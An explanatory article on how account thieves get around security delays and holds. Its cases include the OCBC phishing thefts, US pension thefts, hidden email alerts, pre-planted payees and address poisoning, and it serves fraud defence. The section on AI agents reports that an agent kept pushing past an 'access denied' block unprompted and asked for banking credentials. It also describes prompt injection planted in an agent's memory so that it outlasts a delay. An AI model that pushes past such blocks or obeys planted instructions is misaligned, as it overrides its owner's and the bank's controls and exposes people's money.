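# How Attackers Adapt to Security Delays on Compromised Accounts

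## What is a security delay, and what must be true for it to stop a thief?

A security delay is a set wait between when someone requests a sensitive action on an account and when it is carried out, meant to give the account's owner time to object. Banks, pension administrators and cryptocurrency exchanges use these delays, usually lasting hours or days, for actions such as adding a new recipient, raising a transfer limit or registering a new phone. A security delay on a single payment or withdrawal is called a hold. Banks tend to call both security delays and holds "cooling periods".

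These waits guard against account takeover, in which a criminal gains control of someone else's account. The Federal Reserve's *Understanding Account Takeover Fraud* divides the crime into three phases. First, the criminal gets login details through fake messages, fake websites, malicious software or data breaches. The criminal then logs in, studies the balance and transfer limits, and often locks the owner out by changing the password or contact details. Finally, the criminal moves the money. The sequence can take a few hours.

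A security delay can stop a thief who has the correct password because it does not require the bank to tell thief from owner at login. The bank accepts a request, alerts the owner through a phone number or email address already on file, and waits before carrying it out. An owner who did not make the request can cancel it during the wait. Locking the owner out is also risky for the thief, since an owner who cannot log in will probably call the bank. Without a delay, the money may be gone before that call.

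### The OCBC thefts of December 2021

Singapore is a good running example because its banks have repeatedly added delays since a wave of thefts in December 2021 and have published most of the rules.

The thefts hit customers of OCBC, one of Singapore's three big local banks. The country's finance minister described the method to Parliament in early 2022, in a statement that Finextra published. Criminals sent text messages under a forged sender name, so many appeared in the same thread as the bank's real messages. The messages linked to a near-perfect copy of OCBC's website. When customers entered their login details and one-time passwords there, the criminals used them to take over the accounts and transfer money out, without breaching the bank's own systems.

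Losses started small, with 26 customers reporting about S$140,000 lost between 8 and 17 December, but over the three days of the Christmas weekend 186 customers lost about S$2.7 million (OCBC, 2021). *Police Advisory On Phishing Text Messages Targeting OCBC Bank Customers* (Singapore Police Force, 2021), dated 30 December, listed at least 469 victims and S$8.5 million in losses, based on the police reports made by then. The final toll was 790 customers and S$13.7 million, about 80% of it lost between 23 and 30 December (OCBC, 2022).

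Victims typically learned of the theft from notifications of transactions they had not made, after the money had left. Some noticed nothing until OCBC contacted them, and others could not get through because worried customers had swamped the call centre. *$2 million from scams recovered, 121 local bank accounts frozen* (Low, 2022) reports that police had recovered about S$2 million, roughly a seventh of the total, by 13 February 2022. OCBC later repaid every victim in full as a one-off gesture, but the thieves still kept most of the money.

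### The delays that followed

OCBC's first new delay was a 24-hour wait on setting up a digital token, the software on a customer's phone that proves the customer's identity to the bank. The bank imposed it on 31 December 2021, according to its *Media Statement on anti-scam security measures* (2022). A stolen one-time password works only once, but a thief who uses it to activate a token on another phone gains lasting control without having to trick the victim again. The finance minister called the wait an extension of the bank's cooling period, so a shorter wait was apparently already in force while the thefts went on.

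On 19 January 2022, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates the country's banks, and the Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS), their trade body, announced an industry-wide minimum wait of 12 hours before a new token could become active on a phone. *MAS and ABS Announce Measures to Bolster the Security of Digital Banking* (ABS, 2022) also lists an equally important requirement that banks alert a customer's existing phone number or email address when anyone asks to change it.

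OCBC reported at the end of that month that it had seen no further fraudulent transactions from the scam for several weeks. The token wait may have helped, but the bank had also phoned every customer who requested a token, cut default transfer limits and taken links out of its messages. The figures don't separate the effect of the delay from that of the other measures.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework has required the 12-hour wait since 16 December 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* briefing. The framework assigns duties to banks and telecoms companies, and a firm that neglects them can become liable for a customer's phishing loss. For 12 hours after a token becomes active, its holder cannot carry out "high-risk" actions. These include adding a payee (a saved payment recipient), raising a transfer limit, and switching off transaction notifications, according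 to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Dealing with Digitally Enabled Scams* (2023). Each would help a thief move a large sum quickly or without being noticed.

A newer rule, which took effect on 15 October 2025, applies to the transactions themselves. It covers personal current and savings accounts of at least S$50,000 at seven major retail banks. Under the terms in the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025), the bank adds each digital transaction to the amount that has left the account in the past 24 hours. If the total exceeds half the balance, the bank either holds that transaction and all later ones for 24 hours or rejects them. If an account holds S$100,000, a first transfer of S$40,000 goes through, but a second of S$20,000 within 24 hours brings the total to 60% and triggers the rule. The rule does not stop the first transfer, though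 the bank's other fraud checks might.

The S$50,000 floor is a compromise, since a lower one would catch far more legitimate payments. But it may leave out many people like the victims of 2021. Those victims lost about S$17,000 on average, which suggests that many had less than S$50,000 in their accounts.

DBS, another of the three local banks, then widened the 12-hour wait. It told customers on 20 February 2026 that from 7 March the wait would also apply to new transfer recipients, higher transfer limits and changed contact details, as reported in Mothership's *DBS to introduce 12-hour waiting time to increase transfer limits* (2026); OCBC and UOB already had similar waits. The older rule starts only when someone sets up a token, while the newer one applies every time someone makes one of these changes, even from a phone the bank has known for years. According to DBS's *Cooling Period for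 selected digibank transactions*, alerts and one-time passwords still go to the old contact details during the 12 hours. Requests to lower a transfer limit take effect at once.

### Unauthorised and authorised fraud

The OCBC thefts were unauthorised fraud, meaning that someone other than the account holder made the payments without the holder's consent. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the criminal tricks the account holder into making the payment, for example to a fake investment or a supposed lover. Singapore's police count similar cases as "self-effected transfers".

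The Shared Responsibility Framework excludes authorised payments, even when a scam prompted them, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. The 24-hour hold covers these payments too. The Association of Banks in Singapore justifies the hold as a "cognitive break" for victims who authorised the transaction themselves. Victims moved the money themselves in more than 80% of Singapore's scams in the first half of 2026, according to Chris Banks (2026), in *Banks cannot fight modern scams with fragmented data*.

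APP fraud is much harder to stop with a delay than account takeover is. A takeover victim who gets an alert about an unknown payee only needs to recognize that someone else made the request. An APP fraud victim made the request themselves and expects the alert, so the extra hours help only if they stop trusting the scammer.

### The five conditions

For a delay to stop a theft, five things have to be true at once.

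1. The delay has to start. Every rule has a trigger, and whatever falls outside the trigger goes through at normal speed. Singapore's 24-hour hold exempts recurring standing instructions and payments to recognised billing organisations, and the bank applies the 50% test to each account separately, not to the customer's total. Thieves attack this condition by acquiring trusted status, meaning the lighter checks that a payee, address, device or location gets because of its age or past use. A payee added weeks before the theft is no longer new on the day. Device exemptions work the same way: a criminal who acts through the owner's own phone never sets off a wait that applies only to new devices. The October 2025 rule holds up better than most against an aged payee, because customers cannot pre-authorise recipients to escape it.

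2. The owner has to be told. DBS's practice of alerting the old contact details serves this condition well. The 24-hour hold is weaker on this point. According to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025), notice of a hold appears on the channel that the customer used for the transaction. That suits a tricked owner, who is looking at the app. In a takeover the person looking at that screen may be the thief, and the owner then depends on the bank's separate transaction alerts. Silent waiting attacks this condition: the thief keeps the owner from noticing anything until the delay runs out.

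3. The owner has to recognise the threat. An alert that the owner takes for routine, or for part of a process that a helpful caller has just explained, does nothing. Reassurance is the attack here, and it works best in APP fraud, where the victim already trusts the criminal.

4. The owner has to be able to cancel in time. In December 2021 this failed for some OCBC customers simply because nobody could take their call. The bank now lets customers cancel a held payment in the app, and offers a "kill switch" that suspends access to the accounts. OCBC's *Shared Responsibility Framework* page also describes a sensible asymmetry: cancelling takes a few taps, while releasing the money early takes a visit to a cash machine with a card and PIN, which a thief working remotely does not have. If nobody acts, though, the money goes out after 24 hours. The framework allows a stricter design, in which the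 bank blocks the payment until it reaches the customer and gets a positive confirmation. An owner who is asleep or travelling loses money under the first design and keeps it under the second. A thief who locks the owner out puts this condition under strain, as does any surge of reports that overwhelms the bank's staff.

5. No undelayed route may give the thief the same gain. While a DBS customer's request for a higher limit is pending, transfers within the old limit still go through. The 24-hour hold does not touch withdrawals at branches and cash machines. Thieves exploit such gaps by switching, either to another action on the same account or to another method altogether, such as talking the owner into paying. Criminologists call this displacement: crime that moves to another method, target or place because the first became harder.

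The five conditions are hard to meet together. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about 59% of the time. Real thieves should beat a delay more often than this figure implies, because they can look for the weakest condition and target it. But every strategy has drawbacks for the thief. Waiting risks discovery, preparing a payee leaves a trace, and a long phone call takes labour, so a delay that a determined criminal can beat may still deter many others.

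### AI agents

Account owners have begun to give access to AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email, files and payments. In December 2026 OCBC said it had blocked outside agents such as Meta's Muse from its banking services (Koh and Chee, 2026, *OCBC blocks AI agents like Muse from transacting on users’ behalf*). When the newspaper tested Muse, the agent first met an "access denied" page, but it kept trying without further prompting, reached the login page and asked the user for her credentials. The particular danger is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in a web page, document or other content as if its user had given them. A hijacked agent is in much the same position as a thief with the right password, because its access is genuine. The head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, warned that a bank does not know whether an agent has its customer's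 full authorisation or is acting within its instructions (Goh, 2026, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). A natural remedy is to make the agent's sensitive actions wait for the owner. But a planted instruction can remain in place during the delay if it gets into the agent's persistent memory, which is text the agent stores and reads again in later sessions. The tricks that thieves have developed against bank delays may therefore work with hijacked agents too.

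## How do thieves wait out a delay without the owner noticing?

Heide Bartnett, a retired employee of the healthcare company Abbott Laboratories, had $362,510.84 in her company retirement account at the end of 2018. By the middle of January, a thief had taken $245,000 of it. The plan required a new bank account to be on file for seven days before money could go to it, which should have protected her, but the thief waited ten days.

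Bartnett sued, and her complaint follows the theft almost day by day. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois summarized her account in *Bartnett v. Abbott Laboratories* (2020), when it decided which of her claims could go ahead. A court takes the plaintiff's facts as true at that stage, so the opinion doesn't establish that they are. But the basic sequence has decent support. Groom Law Group's *New Lawsuit Alleges Fiduciary Breaches by Plan Sponsor and Recordkeeper* (2020) reports that the complaint draws on an internal investigation by Alight Solutions, the company that ran the plan's website and call centre. Groom's *Cybertheft Lawsuit Court Dismisses Fiduciary Breach Claims Against Plan Sponsor* reports that Alight later told the court it generally agreed with her description of how the thief had done it, while denying liability. Bartnett's claims about what would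 have saved her money are more open to dispute.

Late on Saturday 29 December 2018, the intruder used the website's "forgot password" option, entering Bartnett's date of birth and the last four digits of her social security number. The site offered security questions or a one-time code sent to her email address. The intruder chose the code, entered it successfully, changed the password and added a SunTrust bank account that was not hers. Bartnett has no record of receiving the code.

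On 31 December a caller claiming to be Bartnett told the call centre that an online withdrawal had failed. The representative explained the seven-day rule and said the money could be withdrawn the following Monday, 7 January. The thief seems to have tried to take the money at once and probably hadn't planned to wait.

On 4 January Bartnett's husband could not log in because the thief had changed the password. He reset it by answering a security question, and Bartnett got an email confirming the change. All the money was still in the account.

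The thief rang again on 8 January. The representative skipped the security questions and sent another code to Bartnett's email, which she again has no record of receiving. According to NAPA, a US trade association for retirement plan advisers, the caller said the money was for buying a house. The representative approved a transfer of $245,000 to the SunTrust account. The thief phoned the next day to check on the transfer and learned that the funds would be available on 14 January. A letter telling Bartnett about the transfer went out on 9 January and reached her on the 14th. She called on the 15th, and Alight froze the account immediately.

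### The warnings Bartnett received

Bartnett had at least one warning before the money left, and perhaps two.

The less certain one is a paper notice about the new bank account. In the court's summary, Bartnett received it on 1 January. NAPA, quoting from the complaint, reports that the defendants mailed it that day. NAPA's version is more plausible because the US postal service does not deliver ordinary mail on New Year's Day. It also fits Bartnett's argument that the post was too slow for her to challenge the new account in time. Her second letter took five days. At that speed, the first would have arrived around 7 January, nine days after the thief added the account and one day before the payout request. On those assumptions, the seven-day delay had run out before the notice came.

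The failed login on 4 January was a clearer warning, and it came in time. But people forget passwords, and a couple sharing an account may each assume that the other changed something. The third of the five conditions, that the owner recognises the threat, seems to have failed. The new password also did not remove the SunTrust account, which stayed on file while its seven days ran out. Two password changes and a new bank account within a week would have been a good reason for Alight to suspend the bank account until someone had reached Bartnett on a phone number she had used before.

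Bartnett's main complaint is that she was told about the new bank account by letter, though she preferred email. She alleges that an email would have let her challenge the account before any money moved. But the thief apparently obtained two codes sent to her email address. Groom Law Group infers that the thief could read her email and may have intercepted messages the thief was expecting. The message about her husband's password reset got through, which is consistent with this inference because the thief had no reason to expect it. If Groom is right, an emailed notice about the SunTrust account might also have been intercepted. The letter was slow, but a thief working from far away would have had trouble removing it from her letterbox.

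Groom is not neutral here, because it later represented defendants in a similar case, and an explanation that starts with the customer's email suits companies like Alight. Alight said in a statement to PLANSPONSOR, reported in *Lawsuit Claims Impostor Fooled Abbott Labs into Distribution*, that such thefts can begin with credentials stolen elsewhere, often through insecure email. Still, somebody entered those codes, and the simplest explanation is that they had access to the inbox.

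Police traced the logins to an internet address in India. Bartnett got back $108,485, made up of withheld tax and $59,494 that SunTrust recovered, which left her about $136,500 short. Abbott Laboratories' *Abbott Defendants' Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint* (2020) confirms that she rejected a further payment from Abbott, which was 10% of the stolen money according to her complaint. In October 2020 the court dismissed her claims against Abbott but let her pursue Alight for breach of its duties to plan members and for unfair business practice. Alight had cited its security measures as evidence of adequate care, but the judge was unpersuaded because those measures had failed to stop the theft. In February 2021 he also dismissed an amended claim against Abbott but let Bartnett try again.

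### A delay that nobody applied

In Paula Disberry's case, the delay failed in a different way. She left Colgate-Palmolive in 2004 and later moved to South Africa, keeping $751,430.53 in the company's 401(k) plan, a common type of US workplace retirement account. Alight also ran this plan's call centre. According to NAPA's summary of her 2022 complaint, a thief spent almost two months taking over her identity with the plan before asking for any money.

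The thief first called on 29 January 2020, posing as Disberry and asking to update her contact details. Alight posted a temporary PIN to her address in South Africa, and someone intercepted it. On 24 February the thief used it to set a permanent PIN and replace the phone number and email address on file. The thief added an American bank account on 9 March. On 17 March the thief changed the postal address to one in Las Vegas and requested the entire balance. The plan processed the payment on 20 March and sent a cheque to the new address.

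Disberry alleges that the plan's own procedures required a 14-day wait after a change of address. If so, the money should have stayed in the account until 31 March. Bartnett's thief had to wait out a delay, but if the allegation is correct, the delay in Disberry's case never started. That means the first of the five conditions failed, and lengthening the delay to 30 days would have made no difference.

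No court decided whether Alight skipped the wait. Judge Colleen McMahon mentioned the allegation when she refused to dismiss the claim against Alight in December 2022, according to ASPPA, an association of pension professionals. She dismissed the claim against the bank that had issued the cheque. Bloomberg Law's *Colgate-Palmolive 401(k) Theft Suit Reaches Tentative Settlement* (2024) reports that the remaining parties reached a tentative settlement in September 2024. Kelley Drye's *Colgate-Palmolive 401(k) Theft Case Settles on Undisclosed Terms, Leaving Open Questions* explains that the terms are secret and that the settlement ended the case without a ruling on who must replace the stolen money.

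A 14-day wait alone probably wouldn't have saved her either. Disberry didn't discover that she could not log in until around August 2020, more than four months after the wait would have expired. By 17 March the thief controlled the phone number, email address and postal address on file, so a notice sent to any of them would have gone to the thief. The wait could have helped only if someone had used that time to contact her through her old details.

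According to Disberry's complaint, the same thief also changed some of her details at another of her pension funds, the Momentum Gibraltar Pension Plan. That plan sent notice of the change to her previous phone number and email address and called her financial adviser, and the thief got nothing. Colgate-Palmolive's separate traditional pension also kept its money, partly by demanding proof of identity before paying. It is unusual to see one thief try three plans belonging to the same owner, and the comparison suggests that contacting the owner works better than simply waiting. But the plans differed in several ways and the account comes from Disberry's side, so the comparison can't show which precaution mattered most.

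The two thefts also suggest that relying on any one channel is risky. Bartnett's email was probably compromised, while her post was merely slow. Disberry's post was compromised, but Alight might have reached her by phone or email if it had tried before the thief replaced those details. In both cases, a plan that sent every important notice by at least two routes, using contact details from before the suspicious activity, would have had a better chance of warning the owner in time.

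Neither thief was especially quiet. Alight's investigation found at least seven further calls and 11 further login attempts connected with Disberry's account in the first half of 2020. The institution had many signs of trouble, but the owner did not hear about them. That may be typical of retirement accounts, which people can go months without checking.

How often this happens is unclear. About 126 million Americans had workplace accounts of this general kind in 2023, with over $9 trillion in them, according to GAO's *Retirement Plans* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency. But the report is about data privacy and doesn't estimate thefts, and the 11 lawsuits it counts concern the use of members' data for marketing. According to the report, wider sharing of members' data increases the risk of identity theft, which matters when a birth date and four digits are enough to begin a password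 reset. Lawsuits are also a poor guide to how often delays work, because an owner who cancels a fraudulent request in time has little reason to sue.

### Hiding the alerts

Bartnett's email may have been compromised, but in a group of payroll thefts, criminals almost certainly hid the warnings. *Investigating targeted "payroll pirate" attacks affecting US universities* (Microsoft, 2025) describes a group that tricked university employees into giving up their login details and one-time codes. The criminals entered the employees' work email and set up inbox rules that deleted messages from Workday, the system that handles their pay. They then changed the bank account that received the salary. Workday sends an email about such a change, but the inbox rules kept the employees from seeing it.

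Payday had an effect similar to a security delay, because the thief had to keep the employee from noticing until the next salary went out. Microsoft did not describe a formal delay here. The inbox rule kept the employee unaware without anyone having to watch the account, but it left a trace that an administrator could find. The deception usually ends on payday, when the employee sees that no money has arrived. A text message to a phone number already on file would get around the rule, unless the thief had changed the number first.

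The theft of the internet address perl.com shows that an owner can overlook a change for months when the website still works. According to *The Hijacking of Perl.com* by brian d foy (2021), an editor of the site, the thieves appear to have gained control of the registration in September 2020, probably by deceiving the company that managed it. In December they moved the registration to another company but did not change the settings that directed visitors to the real website. The owners lost control of the site only in late January 2021, after a second move. foy thought the quiet period helped the thieves avoid immediate detection.

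Domain names have their own security delay. Under the rules at the time, a change of owner or a transfer could block another transfer for 60 days. The case is weak evidence that the thieves were waiting for such a lock to expire. The gap between September and December was long enough to outlast one, but the second gap was shorter than 60 days and they moved the name anyway. The case is still good evidence that their silence was deliberate, or at least useful to them.

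The messaging service Telegram has a rule that gives thieves a more direct incentive to wait quietly. A newly connected device cannot log out the account's other devices for its first 24 hours, according to Telegram's developer documentation. The owner therefore has a day to remove an intruder before the intruder can log out the owner's devices. A thief who wants to keep the account has good reason to avoid notice until then, although the rule doesn't show how many thieves do this.

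### How likely is the owner to notice?

A simple model helps to separate the value of a longer delay from the value of an alert. Suppose an owner checks the account at random times, on average *r* times a day. The chance that *D* days pass without a check is e^(−rD). Suppose also that the bank sends one alert, which the owner reads and understands in time with probability *a*. The thief goes unnoticed only if the owner misses the alert and also makes no check. If those two things are independent, then:

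P(owner notices within D days) = 1 − (1 − a)e^(−rD)

The table gives results for someone who checks once a week on average and someone who checks once a quarter (every 91 days).

| Length of delay | Weekly checker, no alert | Weekly checker, a = 0.9 | Quarterly checker, no alert | Quarterly checker, a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 13% | 91% | 1% | 90% |
| 7 days | 63% | 96% | 7% | 91% |
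| 14 days | 86% | 99% | 14% | 91% |

Without an alert, a 24-hour delay does little to protect an owner who checks the account weekly, and a seven-day delay does little for one who checks quarterly. A good alert makes both owners much more likely to notice. Without any alert, the weekly checker would need a delay of about 16 days to have a 90% chance of noticing, and the quarterly checker would need about 210 days. Nobody would accept a seven-month wait to add a bank account, so nearly all the protection for rarely opened accounts has to come from the alert.

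This is also why hiding alerts is valuable to a thief. An inbox rule that deletes the bank's message reduces *a* from 0.9 to zero. With a 24-hour delay, the weekly checker's chance of noticing falls from 91% to 13%. The bank knows only that it sent the message, so it may believe that the protection is still working.

The values of *r* and *a* are illustrative, and real ones would vary a lot between owners. The model also leaves out several important factors.

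An owner can check an account without noticing that anything is wrong. Bartnett's husband tried the account within a week, which the formula would count as noticing the problem. If owners recognise the problem at only half of all checks, the chance that someone who checks weekly will notice it within seven days falls from 63% to 39%. Banks can raise those odds by showing pending changes prominently at login, where even someone who only came to look at the balance will see them.

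How quickly an alert arrives also matters. An email that arrives within a minute leaves the owner almost the whole delay to act, but a letter that takes eight days arrives after a seven-day delay has ended.

Owners who miss the alert are probably more likely to miss their usual account check too, for example because they are in hospital or travelling without a phone. If none of the 10% who miss the alert open the account that week, a weekly checker's chance of noticing within seven days is 90% instead of 96%, and a longer delay helps only once these owners return.

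The 63% figure, which assumes random checking, is too pessimistic for someone who looks at the account every Sunday, because any seven-day delay includes a Sunday. But the thief may be able to choose when the delay starts. Bartnett's thief got in on the Saturday before New Year, and the OCBC thefts in Singapore peaked around Christmas, when people are distracted and call centres may be short-staffed. Neither case proves that the criminals chose the date for that reason.

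### Are most thieves too impatient to wait?

A good reply to all this is that most thieves are in a hurry, as the OCBC thieves seem to have been. The owner may change the password, the bank may spot the login, or another criminal who bought the same stolen details may get there first. If most thieves abandon an account they cannot empty today, even a silent 24-hour delay prevents a lot of theft. The formula would leave out this benefit because it counts only the thefts that an owner notices.

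This is probably right about many thieves, and it's a strong argument for having some delay, but a weaker argument that a delay will keep working. Most of the evidence of haste comes from thefts where the money could leave immediately, so the criminals had no reason to wait. Bartnett's thief was also in a hurry until the seven-day rule made hurrying useless, and then came back after the rule allowed a payment. We can't tell from one case how many others would do the same.

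The formula suggests when waiting is worthwhile. Take a balance of $245,000, a seven-day delay and a thief who gets everything if the owner fails to notice. If the owner checks weekly and has a reliable alert (*a* = 0.9), the thief gets about $9,000 on average. That rises to about $90,000 if the thief can suppress the alert, and to about $227,000 if the owner checks quarterly and has no alert. A thief who expects the owner to hear about the theft has reason to hurry, but one who controls the owner's email, or has picked an account the owner rarely opens, gives up little by waiting a week.

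Waiting also takes little work. A criminal with fifty stolen accounts can let all fifty delays run at once, then return to whichever accounts are still accessible. Payees added in advance for a later theft can also be left in place with little effort, and the same could be true of instructions planted in an AI agent. Banks and pension administrators could show how often criminals wait out a delay if they recorded how many fraudulent requests the criminal abandoned during it, how many the owner cancelled and how many went through when it ended.

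## How do attackers get a payee or address trusted before they use it?

Bartnett's thief asked for the money first and then had to wait out the seven-day rule. A more careful thief could add a payee while no money is at stake, let the waiting period pass, and leave the payee in the account until there is something worth taking. The delay would already be over when the thief made a large payment.

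A longer delay does little to stop a thief who adds a payee well before using it. Each extra day risks discovery once the thief has asked for the money, but before then waiting a week is almost as easy as waiting 12 hours. The thief can also time the theft for the arrival of a bonus or the proceeds of a house sale. The main difficulty is keeping access to the account or regaining it later. A planted payee can survive a password change, as the SunTrust account in the Bartnett case did, but the thief still has to log in to use it.

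### From new payee to large payment

At DBS, a new payee becomes usable after the 12-hour wait unless the owner responds to the alerts. The thief might then send it a few dollars to check that the payment works and to give the payee some history. The thief might make the large payment weeks later, when the payee is no longer new.

The benefit of using an existing payee depends on the institution. New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme tells customers that payments to existing payees may skip "confirmation of payee", which compares the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account. That exemption probably matters more when the owner is tricked into making the payment, since a thief in control of the account can type the right name. Cryptocurrency exchanges offer a clearer advantage. According to Bybit's *On-chain Crypto Withdrawals*, the exchange asks for an emailed code and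 a second login code before sending funds to an unverified address, but asks for neither when the address is verified and the customer's approved-address list is switched on.

Banks rarely publish how their fraud software scores a payment, but it probably considers how long the payee has been on the account. Banks are also more lenient with familiar phones. But trusted status doesn't remove every check. DBS warns that it may still delay some transfers by up to 24 hours.

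### Why an alert about a new payee is easy to ignore

An alert about a new payee is less alarming than an alert that S$20,000 has left the account, because the owner hasn't lost any money yet. An owner who logs in to check will find the right balance and no strange transactions. Customers also get this alert whenever they pay a new plumber or landlord, so they learn to dismiss it.

This is an inference from how the alerts work, and banks could test it by publishing how often customers respond to each kind of alert. Account owners can miss large payments too. The Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman describes a customer, Ms B, who took about a week to notice an unauthorised £88,000 payment from her HSBC account. She had rung the bank because she doubted an earlier security call was genuine. Staff discussed a blocked €4,000 payment that had never existed, and she assumed everything had been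 resolved.

Still, the new-payee alert has the big advantage of arriving before any money moves. If the bank does not hold the later payment, this is the only alert that comes in time, though it is also the one owners are most likely to ignore.

### How often do thieves prepare payees?

Published cases of a thief adding a payee to a victim's bank account and waiting days to use it are hard to find. The documented thefts tend to be faster. In *DRN 5045074*, a decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms, a fraudster got into a business's Barclays accounts. The first four payments failed, two because Barclays blocked them, partly for their size. The fraudster then moved to another of the business's accounts, set up a new payee and began making smaller payments the same afternoon. Miss Z, who held the card reader, had deleted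 the bank's app at the fraudster's request and could see only prompts to enter her PIN.

Cases may be scarce partly because thieves often don't need an old payee, especially when they target businesses. If a new payee can receive a large payment the same day, a thief has little reason to add one weeks ahead. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6166762*, the ombudsman found that a company's payment to a scammer was not unusual enough for its provider, Zempler, to step in. The company often made large payments to different recipients, so a new payee did not stand out. Hanson (2025), in *DRN 5222268*, similarly reasoned that companies take on new suppliers from time to time and that a payment firm need not intervene each time unless something else looks wrong.

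Published decisions are also a poor place to look for cases. They mostly concern whether the bank should refund the customer, which may not depend on when the thief added the payee. Some of the waits are also recent. DBS has applied its 12-hour wait to new payees only since March 2026, so thieves targeting its customers had less reason to prepare before then. The lack of cases is therefore only weak evidence that thieves don't do this.

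Fraudsters do sometimes create their own accounts well before using them. According to eSecurity Planet's *Beware of Sleeper Fraud Accounts* (2017), the fraud-detection company DataVisor found that 44% of fraudulent accounts on online services sat idle for at least a week before an attack, and 37% for three months or more. No real owner was getting alerts about these accounts, so waiting was much safer than it would be with a payee added to someone else's bank account.

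### Starting with small payments

The best figures on gradual build-up come from authorised fraud. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which uses data from British banks, records 61,501 payments in 6,335 romance scams in 2025, or 9.7 per case. That was the highest of its eight scam types, compared with an average of about 2.1 for all authorised push payment fraud. UK Finance says that romance scammers build trust over time and usually ask for smaller amounts at first.

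These payments can also make a later, larger one look more normal to the bank. In a case before the Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman, the tenth payment to a scammer was for more than £10,000. The victim's relative argued that this payment should have triggered an alert, even if the first ones were fairly small.

But the 9.7 figure doesn't show that thieves who take over accounts work the same way. UK Finance counted 37,646 cases of takeover through online, phone and app banking in 2025, with losses of £104.4 million, but doesn't report how many payments each involved. The incentives also differ. A romance scam victim knows about every payment, and each one can deepen their commitment. In a takeover, the owner doesn't know about the payments, so each one is another chance for the thief to get caught. The thief might risk one or two small payments to test a payee, but would have little reason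 to make ten. Even in romance scams, the count may mostly reflect how long the victim believed the story, rather than a plan to build a payment history.

### Approved-address lists

Many cryptocurrency exchanges let customers restrict withdrawals to a list of approved addresses, and impose a delay before a newly added address can be used. Crypto.com introduced such a delay after thieves withdrew funds from customers' accounts in January 2022. The exchange's systems had approved transactions without the second login code customers were supposed to enter. According to *Crypto.com Security Report & Next Steps* (2022), the incident affected 483 users, and the withdrawals came to about 4,836 ether, 444 bitcoin and US$66,200 in other currencies. At the prices in TechCentral.ie's *Crypto.com confirms $34m hack caused by 2FA bypass exploit*, the ether and bitcoin were worth about $31 million. Crypto.com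 reimbursed the customers who lost money.

The next day, the exchange added a mandatory 24-hour delay between registering a new approved address and the first withdrawal to it. It also began notifying customers of new addresses and telling them how to report any they hadn't added. These measures are a sensible defence against a thief who adds an address and tries to empty the account at once, but they do much less against one who registers the address a week early, if the customer overlooks the notification. Crypto.com's report doesn't describe the thieves adding addresses in advance, so the incident explains why the rule exists but isn't an example of that tactic.

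Exchanges create a further weakness when they let customers turn the protection on later. Gemini's *What is Withdrawal Protection* describes an optional seven-day wait for new addresses, but addresses saved before the customer turned it on can still be used immediately. Coinbase's *How does whitelisting in the address book work* describes a similar rule for Coinbase Exchange in 2024. Turning on the whitelist immediately approved every saved address and gave the customer eight hours to add more without a wait. After that, new addresses took 48 hours to be approved.

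These rules save honest customers from having to approve all their old addresses again. But a customer who switches the list on because of a suspicious login also approves any address the intruder has already saved. Exchanges could easily fix this by showing the saved addresses, with the date each was saved, and asking the customer to confirm them one by one.

### Changing a supplier's bank details

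Criminals who target businesses often don't need to build trust in a new payee, because they can impersonate a supplier the business already trusts. They get into an email account or intercept messages, then tell the business that the supplier's bank details have changed. If the message arrives before an invoice falls due, the business updates the details and pays the criminal on the normal date. The business itself waits out any delay on the new account and has no reason to object to an alert about the change.

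The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5661362* describes a business that paid £24,394.80 on 14 April 2023 and £28,579.50 two weeks later to someone posing as a long-standing supplier. The business discovered the fraud on 23 May, 39 days after the first payment, when the real supplier chased it for payment. By then no funds remained. A 24-hour hold would almost certainly have expired while the business still believed it was paying its supplier. The second payment may have looked even safer than the first, because the business had apparently already paid the same supplier without trouble.

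In another case, the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5288126*, a business paid €9,500 to an account at Halifax after criminals intercepted its supplier's emails. Halifax contacted the sending bank the day after the money arrived, because the name on the transfer didn't match the account, but only £10.78 was left. If Halifax had held the money until it had checked the name, most of it might have been recoverable.

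UK Finance counted 2,305 invoice and mandate scams in 2025, with losses of £41.3 million, the lowest figures it has reported. Businesses bore 68% of the losses. These cases involved only about 1.6 payments each, but the average payment was roughly £11,000, compared with about £640 in romance scams. This is what we would expect if attackers use the supplier's reputation to gain the trust that they gain through small payments in other scams. The best defence is for the customer to ring the supplier on a number it had before the scam email arrived.

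### Address poisoning

Address poisoning exploits the informal trust people place in their transaction history. Addresses on cryptocurrency networks such as Ethereum are 40 characters long, so people often copy them from past transactions. Wallet software may show only the first and last few characters. The attacker watches the public record for a payment, creates an address that looks like the recipient's, and gets it into the payer's history. This doesn't require access to the payer's account.

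One method is to send the payer a tiny amount from the lookalike address. Common tokens also let anyone record a transfer of zero from someone else's address, so the attacker can make the payer appear to have paid the lookalike before. A third method is to create a counterfeit token and record a fake payment of the same size as the real one.

Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Blockchain Address Poisoning*, measured the practice on Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain (BSC), a cheaper network, from July 2022 to June 2024. For each payment in a major stablecoin, a token meant to hold a steady value, they searched about the next 20 minutes for transfers that put a similar address into the payer's history. An address counted as similar if at least its first three and last four characters matched the real recipient's. They confirmed a theft only if the payer had received a poisoning transfer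 between the genuine payment and the mistaken one. On another research team's corrected data, their detector found 97.2% of the lookalike addresses with no false alarms.

| | Ethereum | BSC |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning transfers | 17.4 million | 252.7 million |
| Addresses targeted | 1.3 million | 16.1 million |
| Payments to attackers | 1,738 | 4,895 |
| Total stolen | $79.3 million | $4.5 million |
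| Median payment to attackers | $2,160 | $85 |
| Average stolen per poisoning transfer | $4.57 | $0.018 |
| Approximate cost of a poisoning transfer | $1 | $0.01 |

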